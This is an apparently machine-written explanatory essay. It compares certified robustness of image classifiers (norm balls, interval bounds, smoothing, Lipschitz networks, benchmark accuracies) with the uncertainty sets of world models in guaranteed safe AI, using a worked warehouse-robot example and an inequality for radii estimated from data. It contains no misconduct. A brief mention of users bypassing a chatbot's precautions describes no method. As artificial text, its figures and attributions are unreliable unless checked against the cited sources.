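# Norm-ball robustness certificates and uncertain world models: how far the comparison holds for guaranteed safe AI

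## Two kinds of certificate and the comparison between them

Robustness certification is a branch of machine learning research that tries to prove that a neural network's output will stay the same when somebody alters its input slightly. Guaranteed safe AI, or GS AI, is a newer family of proposals for proving that an AI system's actions will stay within stated safety limits, given a mathematical description of how the world responds to them. Both aim at a statement of the same logical form. Write $u$ for the thing nobody knows for certain, and $U$ for the collection of values it might take, the uncertainty set. A certificate is then a proof, or a sound probabilistic bound, that

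$$\text{for every } u \in U, \text{ the property holds.}$$

For a classifier, $u$ is the altered input and the property is that the label does not change. For GS AI, $u$ is one candidate description of how the world works, and the property is that the system's action is safe enough if that description is true.

How well results on certified classifiers predict results for GS AI depends on what goes into $U$ in each case. Certified classifiers have about a decade of results, including a loss of accuracy, while GS AI has far fewer. Someone extrapolating from the older field might expect that a system allowed to act only with a certificate will rarely be able to do anything useful.

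### Certifying a classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. In 2013 researchers discovered adversarial examples, which are inputs that a person can hardly tell from the original but that a well-trained classifier gets wrong. In the standard example, a network labels a photograph "panda", then labels it "gibbon" after someone adds a faint pattern of noise. Defenders began to train networks on such images, and attackers devised stronger attacks. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) describes the decade that followed as a game of cat and mouse. A network that survives every known attack may still fail against the next one, so testing cannot end the game. A certificate can end it for one kind of attack, because it covers every permitted alteration, including harmful ones that nobody knows how to find.

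The permitted alterations make up a norm ball, which is the set of all inputs within a fixed distance (the radius, $\epsilon$) of the original. An $\ell_p$ norm measures the distance, and the choice of $p$ settles what counts as near. With $p = \infty$, the distance between two images is the largest change in any single pixel. With $p = 2$ it is the ordinary straight-line distance, which lets one pixel move a long way if the others barely move. Mangal and colleagues define a classifier $F$ as $\epsilon$-locally robust at an input $x$ if

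$$\forall x' \in X,\quad \|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon \implies F(x') = F(x).$$

The definition covers one input at a time, so a network can be robust at one photograph but not at another. It also doesn't require the label to be correct, so a network that gives the same wrong label to every image in the ball around the panda photograph is still robust there.

A certifier is a second program that takes an input and returns 1 for "proved robust" or 0 for "not proved". It is *sound* if it returns 1 only where the network is locally robust. One family of certifiers adds random noise to the input and samples the network's answers, so its guarantees hold only with high probability. The usual standard on a public leaderboard for the field is at least 99.9%. Certifiers differ more in what a 0 means. A *complete* certifier returns 0 only when it has found an adversarial example inside the ball. An *incomplete*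 one may also return 0 because it stopped without a proof, so the network might still be robust.

Suppose an image has two pixels, with brightness $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.3$, and a network answers "panda" whenever the score $x_1 - x_2$ is positive. The score here is 0.3. Within an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 0.1, an attacker lowers the score most by darkening the first pixel to 0.5 and brightening the second to 0.4. The score is then 0.1, so the network is robust at this radius. At radius 0.2, the attacker can move the pixels to 0.4 and 0.5, which lowers the score to −0.1 and flips the label, so no sound certifier could return 1 at that radius.

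Now suppose the network computes the same score in two stages, first $a = 2x_1$ and $b = x_1 + x_2$, then $a - b$. At radius 0.1, a quick certifier that tracks only the range of each intermediate quantity computes that $a$ is at least 1.0 and $b$ is at most 1.1. Its lower bound on the score is therefore −0.1, so it returns 0. Yet no image in the ball has that score, because $a$ reaches 1.0 only when $x_1$ is 0.5, and $b$ reaches 1.1 only when $x_1$ is 0.7. A certifier can therefore refuse a certificate either because the set contains a bad case, as at radius 0.2, or because its bounds are too loose, as at radius 0.1, where a tighter certifier would issue the certificate.

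Researchers accept loose certifiers because tight ones are slow. Complete certification is NP-complete, so in practice running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Mangal and colleagues report that leading tools could need as much as five minutes per image to settle up to 80% of cases on one small network. Incomplete methods often replace the network with a simpler convex approximation. Sidibomma and Samavi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, note that this is faster but usually gives a looser bound.

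Scale also remains a barrier. According to *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), every existing verifier can handle only networks far smaller than modern foundation models, which are large general-purpose networks. The same paper recasts the "for every" claim as a search for a counterexample, an input that meets the stated conditions and produces a forbidden output. If none exists, the network behaves correctly on the whole domain. This formulation does not require the domain to be a ball.

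Users can easily read too much into any of these certificates. The position paper *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) lists among its concerns the security risks that arise when users hear "guaranteed" and expect more than the scheme delivers. For instance, a rotated photograph of the panda still shows a panda, but it generally lies outside a small norm ball around the original, so the certificate for that ball does not cover it.

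### Certifying an action

A robustness certificate covers only how a network's output depends on its input, but whether that output does harm depends on what happens next. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives this as one reason for wanting more than such certificates. It argues that without a model of the world, one can't verify how outcomes depend on inputs, which is often what matters. It also argues that testing alone is too weak for safety-critical systems. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users bypassed its precautions within a day.

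Guaranteed safe AI has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect the world. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* checks the system against the specification, relative to the world model, and produces a certificate that others can audit.

For example, a warehouse robot's planning software might propose a route to a loading bay. The world model describes how the floor, the shelves, the robot's brakes and the people nearby behave as the robot follows that route. The specification might require that the chance of striking a person on one trip be at most 1 in 10,000. The verifier tries to prove that the route meets this limit, and the robot sets off only if the proof succeeds. The planner can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the proof is about the route and its consequences.

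Definition 3.1 in the paper makes this general. A GS AI system is one with a quantitative safety guarantee that world models, specifications and a verifier jointly produce, under three conditions:

1. The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation.
2. The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee with respect to the world model. This may be a proof, a bound on a probability, or an asymptotic assurance (one that a computation approaches the longer it runs).
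3. The world model covers all potential future effects that matter to the specification and, where feasible, conservatively overapproximates them.

The word "overapproximates" is important in the third condition. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a proponent's reply to sceptics, explains it with a temperature example. A model might include only the claim that the temperature in some system will stay below 50 degrees. The claim is inexact, but it can be true, and a proof that rests on it can be trusted. In that post, a world model is sound if everything it implies about the world is true, and complete if every truth about the world follows from it. Safety requires soundness but not completeness. These terms are related to the certifier's soundness and completeness, but here they describe the model. A GS AI guarantee therefore needs both a sound verifier, which is right about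 the set of world models, and a sound set, which contains the true dynamics. The second property is known as coverage.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade the components by how much safety each would give if it worked. World models range from Level 0, where there is none, through black-box simulators learned from data, to Level 4, a model formally verified as a sound abstraction of physical law. Verifiers range from Level 0 to Level 10, with ordinary testing near the bottom and strong guarantees only at the top three levels. Verifier Level 9, a sound upper bound on the probability of failure relative to the world model, is the closest match to a sound certifier for a classifier.

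The formal version, in the paper's Appendix B, shows where the uncertainty set lives. Let $S$ be the possible states of the world, $A$ the actions and $O$ the observations. A policy $\pi$ maps the history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over the next action. A world model is a function

$$m : S \times A \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(O \times S)).$$

Here $\Delta(O \times S)$ is the collection of all probability distributions over the system's next observation and the world's next state, and $\mathcal{P}$ indicates that the model returns a *set* of these distributions for each pair of a state and an action available in it. If every set has a single member, the model is an ordinary probabilistic simulator. Larger sets include credal sets, which are used when the evidence does not justify choosing one distribution.

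The specification $\psi$ assigns each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permissible range. The definition does not dictate how $\psi$ should treat a set of distributions. For a worst-case guarantee one would take the highest probability of harm that any member allows,

$$\psi(\pi, m) = \sup_{p \in m} \Pr\nolimits_p^{\pi}(\text{harm}),$$

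where $p \in m$ is shorthand for choosing one distribution from each set that the model returns. Requiring $\psi(\pi, m) \le \delta$, for some tolerated risk $\delta$, amounts to requiring that for every $p$ in $m$ the probability of harm is at most $\delta$. That is the common form again, with $m$ in the place of the norm ball. The paper's suggestion for modelling people works this way: the model lists a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier has to validate the specification against every one of them.

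The definition also allows a probability distribution over world models, and a guarantee built on one could be an average, weighted by how plausible each model is. The comparison with norm balls concerns worst-case guarantees and applies much less to averaged ones.

In an invented example, the warehouse robot's route crosses one blind junction. The best estimate is that a worker steps out in front of the robot on 0.2% of trips, and that the robot then fails to stop in time in 2% of cases. The collision risk is therefore 0.4 in 10,000, well within the limit. But the records are thin, and the data are consistent with any rate from 0.1% to 0.4% for workers stepping out and from 1% to 5% for failures to stop. If both rates are at the top of their ranges, the risk is 2 in 10,000, and the verifier has to refuse a route that would have passed under the best-estimate model (the nominal model). Suppose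 that at half speed the failure rate cannot exceed 2%. The worst-case risk is then 0.8 in 10,000, and the verifier can certify the slower trip.

### Why the comparison tempts people

In that example, caution makes the robot somewhat slower. Wider ranges would slow it more, and larger uncertainty sets restrict classifiers in the same way. Anything a verifier can truthfully certify over one uncertainty set also holds over any smaller set inside it, but what holds over the smaller set may not hold over the larger one. As $U$ grows, the range of what can be certified can therefore only stay the same or shrink. If a norm ball contains both an image of a panda and an image of a cat, no classifier that tells the two apart can be certified over it. If the probabilities for the worker's behaviour and the brakes could each be anything from 0 to 1, the verifier could report only that the risk of a collision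 is at most 1, which is true but vacuous because it excludes nothing.

Even the widest set may be workable for some properties. Level 5, the top of Dalrymple and colleagues' world-model scale, requires the specification to hold in all possible worlds. They think a designer might treat a sensor this way, but accept that nobody could do the same for social phenomena.

The pessimistic argument starts from the fact that both kinds of certificate require a property to hold for every member of a set. Classifiers have lost accuracy in meeting this requirement, even though a norm ball is small and easy to describe. The set of plausible world models for a warehouse, let alone an economy, is much larger and harder to describe. The pessimist concludes that GS AI is likely to lose at least as much performance, and that certification will take away most of its usefulness.

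Nobody appears to have published this argument in full, but others have made parts of it. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini presented his own field to alignment researchers as a "cautionary tale", but his warning was about alignment research in general. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that he likes formal verification and that many papers on it "substantially over-claim". One commenter under the proponent's reply, who had attended the workshop where the GS AI paper took shape, comes closest to the conclusion when he calls it "risible" to claim that non-vacuous sound overapproximations are feasible. His note is brief and gives no derivation or figures from robustness research.

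Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* reaches a similar conclusion using examples from engineered systems. He expects guarantees, at best, about rough approximations of the physical world over short periods. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, a verification tool showed that the lander's software was free of certain internal faults, but not whether the landing would succeed. This objection concerns what the guarantees cover, so it would hold even if certified classifiers had never lost any accuracy.

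Proponents accept part of this criticism. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* sketches a conservative test for dangerous DNA that would model every protein a virus codes for against every protein on the surface of human cells, and clear the sequence only if no pairing could let the virus into a cell. The post grants that this test would also block some helpful gene therapies, but does not estimate how many. It also limits the ambition to domains that science understands well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and excludes chatbots. The commenter who found the feasibility claim laughable objects that advocates retreat to closed domains when they discuss feasibility but invoke powerful near-future AI when they argue for importance. In *The Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities that drew on more than 100 conference participants, Song, Xue and colleagues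 (2025) list guaranteed safety by design as a research direction and say that current methods cannot give strong assurances about the behaviour of frontier systems.

Verifiers' inability to handle large networks does not by itself rule out GS AI. Hatfield-Dodds argues that model weights are intractable to reason about. The proponent replying to him largely agrees, but answers that the guarantees concern the formal world model. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the GS AI paper, says in a comment in the same discussion that bounding a network's behaviour is unlikely to be practical for transformers, the architecture behind large language models. This is his reason for putting a "gatekeeper" between the network and the world to check a proof attached to each proposed action.

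The shortcut is still partly justified where the certificate itself contains neural networks. The reply allows small neural networks in a world model, and one of the paper's grades of specification uses neural components to recognise human concepts in physical states. If a network decides what counts as "a person in the aisle", the guarantee can fail on an adversarial example against that network. Mangal and colleagues raise the same worry about using a second network to judge whether two images look alike, since an attacker could fool both networks at once.

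Five differences bear on the comparison between the sets. First, a researcher chooses the radius of a norm ball but has to estimate a set of world models from data and expert knowledge, and the estimated set may not contain the true one. Second, every pixel in an $\ell_\infty$ ball varies independently, while the unknowns in a world model often share a cause, as when one wet floor lengthens every braking distance in the warehouse. Third, a classifier's certificate covers a single decision, while a robot's has to cover a sequence of them, over which errors in the model can build up. Fourth, more data may well shrink the set of plausible world models, but it doesn't shrink a radius that somebody fixed by hand. Fifth, a classifier can decline to answer and return nothing, but a robot must still do something when the verifier refuses its route, even if it only stands still in the aisle.

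## Why certifying classifiers costs accuracy, and which causes carry over

Researchers report three accuracies for a robust classifier. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it labels correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share that it still labels correctly after an attack program has searched the norm ball for an adversarial example. The usual program, AutoAttack, combines four attacks. Certified accuracy is the share that it labels correctly and for which a certifier proves robustness. Attacks miss some adversarial examples, and certifiers fail to prove robustness for some images where it holds, so the network's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack.

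### What certification costs at present

CIFAR-10 is a standard benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each colour value has 256 levels, so an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 lets an attacker change every value by up to 8 levels. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust networks with ordinary ones, because robustness papers rarely state how accurate ordinary networks are. On CIFAR-10, ordinary networks with the architectures that robustness researchers favour reach about 96% accuracy, and the best ordinary network reaches 99.5%. In a list that ends in 2024, the most robust network at 8/255 has 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images and 75.28% under attack, though the second figure is not proven.

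Certified networks do much worse. Most of them are ReLU networks, in which each neuron outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports the highest certified accuracies for such networks, 65.08% at radius 2/255 and 35.84% at 8/255. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports slightly higher clean accuracy and slightly lower certified accuracy. SortNet, an older network with a special architecture, beats both at 8/255, with 40.39% certified accuracy.

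ImageNet has larger photographs and a thousand classes, and its certified results mostly use the $\ell_2$ norm. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks with one to two billion parameters and certified 41.2% of test images at radius 36/255 and 22.4% at radius 1. Even a change of radius 1 is small, since spreading it evenly over a 224-by-224 image moves each colour value by less than one level.

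| Test and ball | Network | Clean % | Under attack % | Certified % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no ball | Ordinary, comparable architecture (Bunzel) | about 96 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 2/255 | Adversarially trained (De Palma) | 88.2 | 73.3 | 1.2* |
| | Certified training (De Palma) | 81.6 | 70.6 | 64.4 |
| | Certified training (Melis and colleagues) | 79.2 | 68.4 | 65.1 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | Most robust listed (Bunzel) | 93.6 | 75.3 | – |
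| | Adversarially trained (De Palma) | 78.2 | 41.6 | 0.0* |
| | Certified training (De Palma) | 55.2 | 36.4 | 35.1 |
| | Certified training (Melis and colleagues) | 53.7 | 36.7 | 35.8 |
| | SortNet (Melis and colleagues) | 54.8 | – | 40.4 |
| ImageNet, no ball | Best ordinary (Bunzel) | 91.0 | – | – |
| ImageNet, $\ell_2$ 36/255 | LipNeXt (Hu and colleagues) | 57.0 | – | 41.2 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_2$ 1 | LipNeXt (Hu and colleagues) | 41.0 | – | 22.4 |

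*Results cover only the first 500 test images. A dash means the source gives no figure. Bunzel's attack results for ImageNet use $\ell_\infty$ balls, so they can't be compared directly with LipNeXt's. The ten most robust networks in those ImageNet results average 77.9% clean accuracy.

Comparing 96% with 55% overstates how much accuracy is lost by requiring a proof, because the certified CIFAR-10 networks are also small. De Palma trained one seven-layer architecture in two ways, which allows a fairer comparison. At 8/255, adversarial training, in which the network learns from altered images that an attack has found, gave 78% clean accuracy, while certified training gave 55%. Of the 41-point gap, roughly 18 points come from robust training and the smaller network together, and 23 from requiring a proof. At 2/255, requiring a proof lowers accuracy by only about 7 points.

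### How the certifiers work

Interval bound propagation, or IBP, is the cheapest certifier for a network of this kind. It is the range-tracking method from the earlier two-pixel example, applied layer by layer. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, use a pair of neurons that shows what goes wrong:

$$z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad z_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

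Suppose, with invented numbers, that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the brightness of two pixels relative to mid-grey, that both are 0 in the original image, and that the network answers "panda" while the score $0.35 - z_1 - z_2$ is positive. At radius 0.1, IBP proceeds as follows:

1. Each pixel lies between −0.1 and 0.1.
2. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ therefore lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and so does the difference $x_1 - x_2$.
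3. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so each neuron lies between 0 and 0.2.
4. The two neurons add up to at most 0.4, so the score is at least −0.05.

The network is robust, but IBP fails to certify it. $z_1$ reaches 0.2 only if $x_2$ is 0.1, and $z_2$ only if $x_2$ is −0.1, so they cannot both reach 0.2 at once. When both neurons are active, $x_2$ cancels and they add up to $2x_1$, which is at most 0.2. The score never falls below 0.15.

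A linear relaxation gives a tighter bound by capping each neuron's output with a sloping line, $z \le (h + 0.2)/2$, where $h$ is the ReLU's input. Adding the caps for the two neurons gives $z_1 + z_2 \le x_1 + 0.2 \le 0.3$, so the score is at least 0.05 and certification succeeds. The bound is still 0.1 too loose because the method caps the neurons one at a time. The semidefinite relaxation that Raghunathan and colleagues proposed constrains them jointly and gets closer to the true value. For IBP, the error grows with the depth of the network.

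Randomized smoothing works differently. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input many times over, runs the network on every noisy copy, and answers with the class that wins the most votes. The certificate is for this voting procedure, which is a new classifier built around the old one. Let $p_A$ be a lower confidence bound on the winner's share of the vote, $p_B$ an upper confidence bound on the runner-up's share, and $\Phi^{-1}$ the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The certified $\ell_2$ radius is

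$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) give a short derivation of the formula in *Lipschitz Thinking*. Moving the input by a distance $d$ changes $\Phi^{-1}$ of any class's true share by at most $d/\sigma$. The gap between the winner's value and the runner-up's therefore shrinks by at most $2d/\sigma$, so the winner stays ahead as long as $2d/\sigma$ is less than the original gap. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the radius is 0.64 for shares of 0.9 and 0.1, and 1.16 for shares of 0.99 and 0.01.

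More confident votes increase the radius only up to a point. With two classes, 100,000 unanimous votes give a radius of 3.8$\sigma$ at 99.9% confidence. A large radius therefore needs heavy noise, which makes the network recognise fewer images. On handwritten digits, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) describes smoothing as strong at small radii and markedly weaker at larger ones. Smoothing is attractive because it works with almost any network. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), for example, puts a noise-removing model in front of an existing ImageNet classifier with 88.6% accuracy. But the sampling is slow, and Mangal and colleagues note that researchers typically evaluate such methods on 1% of ImageNet's validation images.

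LipNeXt uses a third kind of certificate, based on the network's Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how fast its scores can change as the input changes. If the top class leads the next by a margin $M$, no $\ell_2$ change smaller than $M/(\sqrt{2}\,L)$ can alter the label. Checking this takes one run of the network. A large margin gives a large certified radius only if $L$ is small. Brau and colleagues show an ordinary network whose margin on one photograph falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, while a network with $L = 1$ has a certified radius of 0.24 on the same photograph.

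### Loose bounds

In 2018, loose bounds were the obvious explanation for the lost accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues tested several certifiers on networks trained without regard to those certifiers. Some of the upper bounds on the error rate exceeded 90%, the error rate of random guessing among ten digits, so they were vacuous. Their own relaxation gave the first useful certificate at radius 0.1 for a moderately large adversarially trained network on handwritten digits.

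Verifiers have improved greatly since then, but they still fail on networks that were not trained to be verifiable. De Palma's adversarially trained network at 2/255 withstands attack on 73% of test images, but a modern verifier, given up to ten minutes per image, could certify only 1.2%. At 8/255, it certified none of the 500 images tested. The networks may well be robust on many of those images, but nobody can prove it in reasonable time.

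Little of this gap remains after certified training. The networks of Melis and colleagues withstand attack on 68.39% of images at 2/255 and have certificates for 65.08%. At 8/255 the figures are 36.69% and 35.84%. Since true robust accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under attack, missing proofs account for at most 3.31 points of the loss at 2/255 and 0.85 points at 8/255, and the rest comes from the networks themselves.

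Loose bounds can affect certified actions too. A verifier for the warehouse robot has to compute a worst case over many world models, and if it handles the unknowns separately, its bound can be loose for the same reason as IBP's bound in the example with $z_1$ and $z_2$. How much this matters depends on the world model. In the blind junction example, multiplying the highest values of the two unknown rates gave the exact worst case. A model with thousands of interacting variables, or one that contains neural networks, would need approximations. A planner has one advantage over a classifier, which is that it can propose twenty routes and needs a proof for only one, while a classifier has to certify the one correct label for the image.

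### Overlapping balls, and the case that no trade-off is necessary

Accuracy may also fall because the radius is too large. Suppose a single number describes each image, with a cat at 0.50 and a panda at 0.65, and the radius is 0.1. The cat's ball runs from 0.40 to 0.60 and the panda's from 0.55 to 0.75. An input at 0.57 lies in both balls and would need both labels, so no classifier can be correct and robust on both images, however it is trained.

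Building on a 2020 result by Yang and colleagues, Mangal and colleagues argue that accuracy, robustness and efficient certification do not conflict in theory when differently labelled images lie far enough apart. They consider this assumption mild and realistic.

Accuracy and robustness are compatible if images of different classes always lie more than $2\epsilon$ apart. A classifier can then label each input with the class of the nearest possible real image. A real panda is at distance 0 from the pandas and more than $2\epsilon$ from the cats. After an attacker moves it by $\epsilon$, it is at most $\epsilon$ from the pandas and more than $\epsilon$ from the cats, so its label doesn't change. The classifier is right on every real image and robust at radius $\epsilon$, and half the difference between the two distances serves as the certificate.

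The construction needs the distance to every possible panda, but a training set contains only some of them. The argument proves that a good classifier exists without showing how much data or how large a network it takes to find one, or why current methods lose 20 points of accuracy.

Some evidence suggests that limited data and network size account for much of the lost accuracy. Hu and colleagues added generated images to the training set and doubled the size of the network, which raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 92.7% and certified accuracy at an $\ell_2$ radius of 36/255 from 73.2% to 81.7%. These joint gains are hard to reconcile with a strict trade-off between the two. But the returns diminish. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement in which each doubling of the training set adds about 5 points of certified accuracy. They also cite a fitted scaling law for uncertified robustness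 at 8/255 that levels off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about a billion times the computation behind a recent record of 74%. We can't tell from the curve alone whether overlap, mislabelled images or something else keeps it below the 96% that ordinary networks reach.

For actions, the counterpart of overlap is a set of plausible world models that require incompatible actions. For example, the data may not show which of two aisles has a wet floor. Each aisle is then unsafe under one of the plausible models, so the verifier must refuse both. This can happen in any uncertain domain, and choosing a smaller radius does not prevent it.

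In another respect, actions are easier to certify than labels, because a single action is often safe enough in many different worlds, while no label is right for both a cat and a panda. The half-speed trip through the junction met the limit for every combination of rates in the data. Disagreement between world models rules out an action only if the action breaks the limit in at least one of them. Still, the gap in the separation argument also applies here, since a route that is safe in every plausible world may exist without the planner finding it or the verifier proving it safe.

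### Training the network to fit the bound

If tight proofs fail on ordinary robust networks, and well-separated classes permit a better result than anyone has obtained, most of the remaining accuracy loss probably comes from the training itself. IBP computes interval bounds during training and penalises the network when the worst score in the range is bad, so the network ends up with weights that keep the ranges narrow.

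In the two-neuron example, one way to do this is to set the weights on $x_2$ to zero. Both neurons then compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$, each lies between 0 and 0.1, and IBP puts the score at no less than 0.15. That bound is exact, and certification succeeds. But the network's output no longer depends on the second pixel, so if that pixel distinguishes a panda from a cat, the network will now confuse them. At the extreme, a network that gives every image the same label is certified at every input. *Position* makes this point about constant classifiers.

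Newer methods weaken the IBP penalty by combining it with adversarial training, using an adjustable weight on the penalty. When Melis and colleagues reduced that weight on a mid-sized image benchmark, clean accuracy rose steadily, while certified accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. So earlier methods lost some accuracy because they weighted the penalty too heavily. Compared with plain IBP training, the method of Melis and colleagues gains about 12 points of clean accuracy and 9 of certified accuracy at a radius of 2/255, but only 5 points and barely half a point at 8/255. This suggests that the easy gains run out as the ball grows. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limits at the larger radius.

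Surprisingly, this work found that the loosest bounds make the best training signal. De Palma, and Melis and colleagues, both attribute this to smoothness, because tighter relaxations make the training objective change abruptly, and so make it harder to optimise than the crude IBP bound. Certified training therefore succeeded more because networks adapt well to a crude bound than because anyone found a tight one.

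Lipschitz networks make a similar trade-off in their design. If every layer has a finite Lipschitz constant, the product of those constants is a valid $L$ for the whole network, but it is usually far too large to be useful. Hu and colleagues keep the product tight by restricting the layers to operations that never stretch distances, such as rotations. This rules out the usual form of attention, the central component of transformers, because it has no finite Lipschitz constant. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. The restriction may limit accuracy less in principle than in practice, since some architectures of this kind can approximate any single-output function with $L = 1$ arbitrarily closely.

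All these methods keep the ball fixed and change the network until the verifier can handle it. The certificate is still true because it applies to the changed network, which is also the one people will use. This approach raised certified accuracy at 2/255 from 1.2% to 64.4% with the same architecture.

Developers can apply part of that remedy to certified action. They can train a policy to be easy to verify, for example by rewarding the warehouse robot for routes with wide clearances and few crossings. Such a policy will probably be slower, just as certified classifiers are less accurate, and experiments with certified controllers are needed to measure by how much. Developers can also choose a coarser world model, such as one in which somebody may step out at any crossing at any moment, rather than one that predicts where each worker will walk. This overapproximation simplifies the proof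 and keeps it sound, but the robot has to slow down at every crossing.

No training procedure can make the world itself fit the bound. Suppose the full-speed route fails verification because the brakes might fail to stop the robot in as many as 5% of cases, and an engineer lowers that limit to 2% so that the proof succeeds. The verifier's arithmetic is correct, but the brakes are as bad as before. This is like shrinking the norm ball so that a classifier can be certified. The engineer could legitimately make the proof succeed by changing the warehouse, either by fitting better brakes or by putting a gate at the junction. Such changes can work very well in a closed site, but they take money and labour at each place and are hardly an option for an economy or an epidemic.

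Smoothing doesn't avoid this problem either. A developer can add noise to a policy's observations and take a vote over its proposed actions, which gives a steadier policy. To smooth the consequences in the same way, the developer would have to replay the trip thousands of times under slightly different conditions. That is possible in a simulator, but the resulting guarantee covers only the simulator.

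In this respect, certified action is harder than certified classification, at least where the difficulty comes from the world rather than the policy. But GS AI won't necessarily be limited to the 1.2% that verifiers achieved without certified training. That figure comes from a network with many interacting neurons, and a hand-written model of brakes and junctions may be simple enough to bound exactly.

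Mistakes in a certificate are also easier to find for a classifier. Brau and colleagues describe a common method for estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant that approaches the true value from below. If the method is stopped early, the constant comes out too small and the certified radius too large. Anyone who has the network can catch this by recomputing the constant from the weights. The warehouse has no weights, so nobody can check the world model's coverage this way.

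## A chosen radius against an uncertainty set estimated from data

A researcher who certifies the panda photograph at radius 8/255 centres the ball on the photograph and chooses the radius, without having to learn anything about the world. Anyone can check whether another image lies inside the ball by subtracting one image from the other and seeing whether the largest absolute difference is at most 8/255. This test settles exactly which images the ball contains, although the ball may leave out alterations that matter.

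The engineer who certifies the warehouse robot's route has a harder job, because the uncertainty set must contain two true rates that the engineer can only estimate: how often workers step out at the blind junction, and how often the robot fails to stop in time. If the set misses either one, the verifier's proof is still valid, but only for warehouses whose rates lie in the set. The certificate therefore depends on coverage, and checking the proof again cannot show whether the set contains the true rates.

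### Computing a radius from records

Suppose the robot enters the junction at full speed, and the engineer sorts what can happen next into ten outcomes, such as "robot passes, nobody near", "robot stops in time" and "collision". The junction and the speed together make one state-action pair, and the outcomes are its $S = 10$ next states. A true distribution $p$ gives each outcome its probability. The engineer records $n = 1{,}000$ passes, and the share of passes that ended in each outcome gives an estimate $\hat p$, which serves as the nominal model. The $L_1$ distance between the two adds up the differences over all ten outcomes:

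$$\|\hat p - p\|_1 = \sum_{i=1}^{S} |\hat p_i - p_i|.$$

Weissman's inequality, named after the information theorist Tsachy Weissman, limits how large this distance is likely to be. It takes four steps to derive:

1. Take any group $A$ of outcomes and compare its share of the records, $\hat p(A)$, with its true probability, $p(A)$. The $L_1$ distance is exactly twice the largest excess of $\hat p(A)$ over $p(A)$ that any group shows. This is because the excesses and shortfalls of single outcomes cancel, so each side makes up half of the distance.
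2. For one fixed group, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent observations strays from its expected value, gives $\Pr(\hat p(A) - p(A) \ge \epsilon/2) \le e^{-n\epsilon^2/2}$.
3. Ten outcomes form $2^{10}$ groups. The empty group and the full group can't show any excess, which leaves $2^S - 2$. The chance that at least one of them goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances, so
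$$\Pr\left(\|\hat p - p\|_1 \ge \epsilon\right) \le (2^S - 2)\,e^{-n\epsilon^2/2}.$$
4. Let $\delta$ stand here for the chance that the set misses the truth (earlier it stood for the tolerated risk). Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\epsilon$ gives the radius,
$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln\left((2^S-2)/\delta\right)}{n}}.$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, the fraction inside the logarithm is 1,022/0.05 = 20,440, and its logarithm is about 9.93. Doubling that and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.0199, whose square root is about 0.14. The uncertainty set consists of every distribution within 0.14 of the recorded one.

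This set is also a norm ball, but in a space of distributions rather than images. It differs from the ball around the photograph in where its radius comes from. The engineer chooses $\delta$ and the list of outcomes, and the records and the inequality determine the rest.

A radius of 0.14 is wide for this purpose. Moving probability from one outcome to another counts twice in the $L_1$ distance, once where it leaves and once where it arrives, so the set allows up to 0.07 of probability to move to any single outcome. Even if the robot hit nobody in 1,000 passes, the set contains a distribution in which it hits somebody on 7% of passes, about 700 times the warehouse's limit of 1 in 10,000. An engineer who cares only about collisions can get a tighter bound from an interval for that one rate, since 1,000 passes without a collision rule out rates above 0.3% at the same 95% confidence. That is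 still 30 times the limit, and only more records can lower it much further.

Sharper inequalities help a little. *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions* (Mardia, Jiao and colleagues, 2018) tightens a classical bound on a related measure of distance for every sample size and every number of outcomes. The gain is largest when there are many outcomes, and the paper discusses how to carry it over to $L_1$ distance. A loose inequality makes the verifier reject routes that the records could have justified, just as a loose certifier fails to certify some of a classifier's robust predictions.

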